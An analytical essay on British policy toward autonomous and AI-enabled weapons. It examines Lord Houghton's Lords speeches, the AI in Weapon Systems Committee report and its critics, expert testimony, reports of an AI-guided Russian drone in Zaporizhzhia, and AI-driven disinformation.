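Drone Wars UK objected that the committee's members all came from the core of the political and military establishment and that some seemed to struggle with the technology. It thought such a committee was never likely to oppose developing AI weapons. Its *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) called the report "hardly radical" and dismissed the government's reply as a public relations document.

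The point about technical knowledge is partly fair, as Houghton's muddled categories show. But the committee had expert advisers, and its recommendations don't depend on those categories. On membership, Browne worked on nuclear arms control and the committee included a bishop, though no member was a prominent campaigner against autonomous weapons. The committee did hear from such campaigners, and Hamilton complained that it had heard from too many.

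Drone Wars UK is probably right that the committee was unlikely to reject AI weapons altogether. But a former Chief of the Defence Staff and two former defence ministers, Browne and Hamilton, signed a report recommending a definition and an international instrument that the ministry opposed. Their support carries more weight with a government than the same request from campaigners. Drone Wars UK itself praised the report's thoroughness and predicted that ministers would find it hard to sidestep.

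It overstated one recommendation by calling it unequivocal support for a treaty. The committee asked for an "instrument", which according to its summary could be a binding treaty or non-binding measures. Publishing the panel's minutes was a small but real concession in the government's reply. But the reply also described "proceed with caution" as the ministry's existing approach, which made it easier for the government to welcome the report while rejecting two of its main proposals.

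### British policy in 2025 and 2026

The Labour government elected in July 2024 largely kept this policy. According to Hansard, Luke Pollard, then Armed Forces minister, told the Commons on 30 June 2025 that Britain would use networks of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems and would always comply with humanitarian law. When an MP asked for specific measures against the harms of autonomous weapons, Pollard mentioned only international dialogue and legal compliance.

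Baroness Chapman of Darlington, a Foreign Office minister, gave the clearest official statement on new rules in December 2025. She said that existing humanitarian law is "robust and adaptable" and that talks should focus on norms of use (Parallel Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2025). This essentially repeats the 2024 refusal. The Attorney-General's remark in July 2026 about conventions "if necessary" left slightly more room for new rules. Neither Pollard nor Chapman offered a definition, set a minimum level of human control or mentioned nuclear command.

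The ministry has done more on buying and building the systems. It now has a National Armaments Director, a post Labour promised in the 2024 debate as part of its answer on procurement, but the director is a ministry official, not the independent group the committee wanted. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the Defence Investment Plan allocates over $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, though this figure isn't the annual account of AI spending that the committee requested.

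In August 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. This partly follows the advice of the committee, which had warned that real-world training data was scarce and recommended sharing it with allies. In September Britain also entered a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy.

Cole and Wilkinson think this investment needs safeguards such as mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use AI. They cite an American strike on a school during the Iran war. An AI system reportedly selected the target, allegedly using outdated data, and the people overseeing it missed the error. If those reports are right, the overseers failed at the job Deverell assigned to human control, so a promise to keep people involved is not enough unless they have the time and information to find mistakes.

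The expert group that Britain prefers has meanwhile drafted the elements of a possible agreement. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that more than 70 states would accept the draft as a basis for negotiations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots says 130 countries support a binding instrument, according to Edwards's *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the treaty's review conference in November 2026 agreed only to more talks, after opposition from the United States and Russia, and left open whether any future rules would be binding. Britain can take part in those talks without changing the position it took in 2024.

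## The personal case for proceeding: speeches from 2023 onwards

Houghton gave his own view of AI weapons in two Lords speeches, in July 2023 while the committee was still at work and in April 2024 after the government had answered its report. He argued that Britain should keep developing the weapons under three kinds of regulation, and later urged ministers not to be too cautious about it. He regards AI-driven disinformation as a greater danger than autonomous weapons. His case for continuing development was reasonable for 2023, but his claim that the technology was mostly a future risk is now out of date, and events since then have shown how little a human decision can amount to.

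### The argument of July 2023

On 24 July 2023 Houghton spoke from "a purely personal and military perspective", according to Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He said that much of the evidence the committee had heard was contradictory or short of facts, and that the technology's capability was mostly a matter of "future risk rather than current reality". He judged that AI offered about as many benefits in war as risks, and listed greater precision, less collateral damage, speed, fewer human casualties, less human frailty and stronger deterrence among the benefits. Shrinking forces, he argued, should not give up such an advantage when their enemies would not, and he suspected that those enemies would use "devious means" to make Britain give it up. He concluded that Britain should proceed with caution and use regulation to reduce the risks.

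Houghton's case is weakest in its balance of benefits and risks. If the experts disagreed as much as he said, nobody could be confident that the two were roughly equal. One risk, such as an accidental war, could also outweigh six benefits. His case therefore depends mostly on the argument about enemies, which is stronger for some weapons than for others. Laura Nolan, a software engineer, told the AI in Weapon Systems Committee in June 2023 that nobody should "sprinkle autonomy fairy dust on everything military". A commander attacking a tank column would rather choose the moment, perhaps when the column enters a ravine, than leave the timing to a drone.

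Houghton used the phrase "proceed with caution" at that same session, five months before the committee put it on the cover of its report. He called it part of the government's underlying policy and attached two limits. He said Britain should never field a weapon whose autonomous output people could not understand or predict, and should keep every weapon it did field under meaningful human control.

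Forecasting is a better test than the comprehension test he had proposed a week earlier, because a commander may understand an attack afterwards without having predicted it. It is also demanding, because, as Nolan said, the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially with the number of interacting components. Ten components with two states each can combine in 1,024 ways, and twenty in more than a million.

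### One drone under three kinds of regulation

Houghton's scheme would regulate AI weapons through international agreement, national control of development and testing, and battlefield rules. All three would apply, for example, to a British drone that can circle for two hours, recognise armoured vehicles with its camera and dive on one without its operator's approval.

An international agreement would determine which targets any state could attack with such a drone. Richard Moyes, who coordinated the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, told the AI in Weapon Systems Committee that he would prohibit systems that target people and systems that keep learning their targets after launch. He also wanted limits on the area and duration of a system's operation. Under those rules the drone could attack tanks but not infantry, and engineers would have to freeze its software before take-off. States have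 agreed no such rules, although *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped* (Hale, 2026) reports that António Guterres called for a global ban in July 2026. Houghton wanted Britain to continue pursuing agreement, but did not suggest that it should wait for one.

National regulation would cover research, trials and the decision to approve the drone for service. Testers would fly it against tanks, tractors and burnt-out hulls, in snow and in towns. If it made no mistakes in 300 independent trials, they could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 1%, but only in conditions like those of the trials. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, told the committee that there was no formal way to test an autonomous weapon, and none in prospect, because a battlefield produces endless situations nobody anticipated.

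On the battlefield, a commander would decide where and for how long the drone could search for targets. The commander might, for example, allow it forty minutes over open country that civilians had left, with an operator able to call it off. Houghton did not want to "bureaucratise the battlefield", but he expected commanders and operators to need a good deal of training.

Testing is the most important part of this scheme. Britain can bind its own forces without an international agreement, but a commander cannot sensibly choose an area for a weapon whose error rate nobody knows. Sharkey's objection is therefore serious. Authorising the drone only for the conditions in which it has been tested would partly answer him. For example, a drone tested successfully only in the desert could not be used over a town.

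Houghton added that no military commander, "certainly no British one", would want responsibility for an AI weapon whose technology and reliability were beyond human control or comprehension. This is believable, since the commander would have to answer for the result. But a commander who was losing a war might accept a weapon they would not want in peacetime. Earl Attlee, a Conservative peer, explained why in the April 2024 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2024). Both sides in Ukraine jam the radio links that carry video from a drone to its operator and commands back to the drone. Attlee said an army fighting for survival would have to use a drone that could find and attack targets without the link, or else lose the war or suffer heavy casualties.

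### Six observations in April 2024

Houghton told the Lords on 19 April 2024 that he was speaking as much from group loyalty as from any hope of adding value. He offered half a dozen observations and stressed that they were his own, not the committee's. They appear in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report* (2024).

He began with the expert witnesses, whom he found too negative. He called some of them "technical doom-mongers" and said others seemed to earn their living by turning a practical problem of battlefield management into an enormously complex ethical one. He also said the technical evidence had been so varied that the committee never quite lost its fear of having missed "some killer fact", so the subject would need continuing attention.

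Third, he said that the committee had come to see that lethal force was already "remarkably well regulated", at least in the armed forces of "more civilised societies", and that humans would nearly always be the deciding factor when any ethical or legal constraint applied. In July 2023 he had told the House that he himself had "just about managed to convince" some of his colleagues that lethal force was highly regulated.

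Fourth, he said that with brutal wars in Ukraine and Gaza, Britain should not deny its own people the benefits of "ethical autonomy", and would be "mad" not to exploit them. Fifth, he pleaded with the minister not to let "undue caution" inhibit progress. He said defence was "impoverished" and so had to be clever and technically ambitious. He ended with conflict in the grey zone, which the committee had not examined.

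Houghton's fear that the experts might have overlooked a decisive fact is hard to reconcile with his plea against undue caution. That possibility justifies a lot of caution, and he gave no test for when it becomes too much.

Houghton compared the regulation of lethal force with that of financial services, and evidently thought lethal force was better regulated. British soldiers work under strict rules on when they may fire. But the Ministry of Defence reviews its own weapons in private, whereas banks answer to an outside regulator. The regulation Houghton praised mostly governs people, and it may not carry over to software.

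### What the sceptical witnesses said

Houghton did not name any doom-mongers, but he had made a similar complaint on 29 June 2023 to a panel of Nolan, Taniel Yusef of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations at Southampton. He told them that half the academics and "people who derive a living from this stuff" seemed to oppose proceeding with caution. This was unfair to Nolan at least, who had left Google because it insisted on pursuing Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video with AI. Houghton himself was advising companies with an interest in military AI.

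These witnesses spoke mostly about battlefield management. Sharkey, who had appeared three weeks earlier, described American marines in Afghanistan who trapped a group of insurgents in an alley and were about to shoot. When the marines noticed that the men were carrying a coffin, they lowered their guns, took off their helmets and let them pass. Sharkey thought an autonomous weapon would probably have killed them all. Engineers could train it to spare people carrying coffins, but then every insurgent would carry one.

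Nolan described two naval pilots who combined a ferry flight with an exercise. One of them selected a dummy missile and fired. The aircraft's software detected a blockage in the tube and switched to another tube, which held a live missile. The software worked as its designers intended, but they had not allowed for an exercise.

Nolan also warned that people are "extremely poor supervisors" of machines that are usually right, because the work is so boring. The week before, she had introduced a bug into her own code by accepting a change from ChatGPT. Her warning is a problem for Houghton, who relies on human control to catch what testing misses. Nolan proposed giving people an active part in the process instead of having them watch a screen.

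Yusef explained that a simple image classifier turns a picture into numbers, calculates a score for each possible label and picks the label with the highest score. In her example, the classifier labelled a cat "dog". She feared that after a mistaken strike, people on the ground would say that civilians had died, while the weapon's record would show a correct calculation that had labelled the place a military base.

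Enemark objected on philosophical grounds, arguing that only humans can weigh civilian harm against military advantage, or distinguish a combatant from a civilian in the sense the law requires. Houghton replied that he would not hand such judgments to machines until someone had "absolutely proven" that machines could make them. Enemark said that nobody could prove an impossibility. Houghton answered that in that case "we will never get to your problem set", and that Britain could still proceed cautiously.

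It was a good reply, but it does not quite meet the objection. If a machine one day gave the same answers as an experienced officer in every test, Houghton would presumably consider the matter proven, while Enemark would say the machine had matched the officer's answers without judging anything. They disagree about whether good results are enough, which no trial can settle.

Enemark also denied that caution and military advantage are opposites, since a weapon introduced too hastily can kill people on the side that uses it. Nolan mentioned the friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot, an American air defence system. One of them, in 2003, killed the two-man crew of an RAF Tornado.

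None of this is doom-mongering, since Nolan and Yusef both said they did not want to ban all autonomous weapons. Nolan would accept autonomy where there was no alternative and the risks were manageable. These views are fairly close to Houghton's, although both women also wanted binding international law. He may have been thinking of other people. Lord Clement-Jones reminded the House in the same debate that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had warned of autonomous weapons that could kill on a mass scale.

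### The replies in the debate

Several peers were keener to proceed than Houghton. Lord Stevens of Birmingham, a crossbencher, wanted to tell the Royal Navy to "continue to proceed with speed", and thought it would be a category mistake to regulate AI as a separate class of weapon. Lord Hamilton had worried that the committee would be Luddite, and was relieved that it was not. Lord St John of Bletso took up Houghton's remark about impoverished defence and complained that the recent Budget had not raised military spending.

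Other speakers remained cautious. The Bishop of Newcastle worried about moving the moral burden of killing on to a system with "no moral capacity and too much opacity". Baroness Hodgson asked whether faster analysis would make wars escalate by leaving nobody time to consider the consequences.

The minister, the Earl of Minto, did not say what would count as undue caution. He agreed with Houghton that AI could make strikes more precise, and said that the forces had to be able to adopt new technology and keep their edge over adversaries. The ministry had around 250 AI projects under way or about to start, and its annual spending on AI research had tripled in three years to more than £54 million. Those figures don't suggest a department paralysed by caution, but they don't show how quickly its projects reach the troops.

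### Autonomy in war since 2023

In 2023 even some of the sceptics agreed that the technology was immature. Paddy Walker, a former cavalry officer who studies autonomous weapons, told the committee that it had "gaping chasms". Sharkey said there was no real evidence yet about tests of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that was apparently fully autonomous.

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage of this drone and several others believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) identifies the drone as a Molniya with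 an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer inside.

These reports are less independent than they look, because they all draw on one New York Times investigation, which El País published in Spanish as *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026). Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in exposing Russian crimes, supplied much of the evidence. A computer in the wreckage shows that the drone could run targeting software, but not that the software picked the petrol station. The finding is probably still right, because the investigators had several drones to compare and outside specialists contributed.

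If so, Houghton's "future risk" had become reality within three years. His description still fits the more exotic fear he mentioned in 2024, of killer robots that achieve "self-generated autonomy".

His claim that humans will nearly always decide is harder to test, partly because he limited it to more civilised armed forces and to cases where an ethical or legal constraint applies. Russia's forces may not count as more civilised. Even so, The Insider reports that operators had first directed the drone used in the attack, which Cole and Wilkinson describe as a weapon with no human involvement. If human agency is defined loosely enough, those operators were the deciding factor.

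The armed forces of Israel and the United States are a better test. Hodgson cited reports that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds on each target that Lavender, an AI targeting system, identified in Gaza. The Bishop of Newcastle spoke of a database of 37,000 potential targets. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve them all in about 206 hours. Israel denies the allegations about Lavender. In the Iran war, people also oversaw the American strike on a school that an AI system had reportedly selected. Cole and Wilkinson note that a UN fact-finding mission has reasonable grounds to think the strike was a potential war crime. If these reports are accurate, humans did decide, as Houghton predicted, but their decisions protected few people.

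The second limit works only if somebody notices that a constraint applies. Attlee imagined a drone that finds an enemy armoured battalion parked in the open, without camouflage, while its crews sit around campfires a few hundred metres away. An officer who had read that enemy morale was collapsing would realise that the unit had given up and would hold fire. The drone's software might register only tanks. Full autonomy would seem safe in this example because no civilians are present.

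Jamming makes it more likely that no officer will be watching, and it affects civilised armies as much as any other. In July 2026 a peer who was almost certainly Houghton still called human agency "the paramount factor". It is defensible to say Britain should insist on that, but the forecast that human agency will remain paramount looks weaker than it did in 2024.

### Disinformation below the level of war

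Houghton believes that political leaders will often avoid open war because it is unpredictable, and will look for other ways to gain an advantage. AI is well suited to this. In July 2023 he said that hostile states could use it, through social media and internet-connected devices, to radicalise people, spread fakes, disrupt national life and eventually destroy the democratic process. He described regulating autonomous weapons as "relatively straightforward" by comparison. In April 2024 he called such uses of AI "far more existentially threatening to our way of life".

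He did not explain at length why regulation would be harder, but applying his three kinds of regulation to an example shows the difficulty. A foreign agency might use a commercial chatbot to write 50,000 posts claiming that a British base has poisoned the local water. An international agreement would achieve little, because the agency would deny everything. No ministry would test or authorise the chatbot as a weapon, because it is an ordinary product that millions of people use for other things. There would also be no battlefield, and no commander whom a court could hold responsible.

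That makes the grey zone harder to regulate, but not necessarily more dangerous. Baroness Helic, a Conservative peer, told the Lords in June 2026 that the stakes of AI were nowhere higher than in warfare. According to UK Defence Journal's *Autonomous weapons an Oppenheimer moment peer warns* (2026), she suggested that autonomous weapons might be a threshold comparable to nuclear weapons. Cole and Wilkinson cite a September 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic on people using AI for cyberattacks and influence operations. The report supports Houghton's view that this activity is real, but it does not show how many minds influence operations change, and Houghton offered no measure of the harm either.

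On 6 March 2025 Houghton spoke in a debate on a Lords report about Ukraine, which he thought had a wider relevance to governments' use of information "in the age of artificial intelligence". He drew on Yuval Noah Harari's history of information networks, *Nexus*. *Nexus* rejects the idea that more information leads naturally to truth and then to wisdom. In Houghton's summary, governments trade truth against order and, as the most powerful institutions, have the greatest interest in hiding inconvenient facts, so letting them supervise the truth is like appointing "the fox to guard the chicken house".

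Houghton gave a British example, saying that successive governments had distorted the truth about the armed forces for at least 15 years and had hidden, among other things, the real cost of nuclear weapons and the state of the reserves. He held one of the two most senior military posts for roughly the first six of those years, and he admitted that he had understood why a "slightly varnished version of the truth" was necessary. He thought President Putin had seen through it anyway.

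AI plays almost no part in this example, but the speech creates a difficulty for his argument about the grey zone. The government is the obvious body to police AI-generated falsehoods, and Houghton had just explained why nobody should trust a government with that job. An independent regulator might do better, as might a rule requiring platforms to reveal who paid for a message without anyone judging whether it is true, but he proposed neither.

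### The warning about technological advantage

Houghton's case for AI weapons depends partly on the advantage they would give a small force. But on 9 October 2024, in a debate on the government's defence review, he warned that a plan that presumed "perpetual technological advantage" would be "a delusion in waiting". Parallel Parliament records his complaint that the reviews of 2010, 2015 and 2020 had each used some "alchemy", such as efficiency or technological superiority, to make a cheaper force seem an acceptable risk.

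The two positions are compatible if Britain needs AI to keep up with other militaries, not to replace soldiers and ammunition. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone shows how quickly an advantage can be lost. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that the computer is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets. Cole and Wilkinson observe that cheap, precise AI systems now let much smaller militaries compete with larger ones, which is encouraging for Britain, with its small army, but equally so for its enemies. If both sides will soon have the same weapons, an agreement to limit them is worth more to Britain than if it could expect to stay ahead.

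Lords Whips (2026) listed Houghton among the speakers for a debate on the armed forces on 16 July 2026. Lord Harlech, who opened it, welcomed more than £5 billion for drones and autonomous systems but thought it was not enough. A former Chief of the Defence Staff then said that such systems were "not the solution to everything" and would form only part of the force. He also warned that troops were already inadequately trained for high-intensity conflict. The speaker may have been Houghton, who has argued something very close to this since 2013, but Westminster Brief's *Future Capability of the Armed Forces* (2026) does not name the speakers, and other former Chiefs sit in the Lords.
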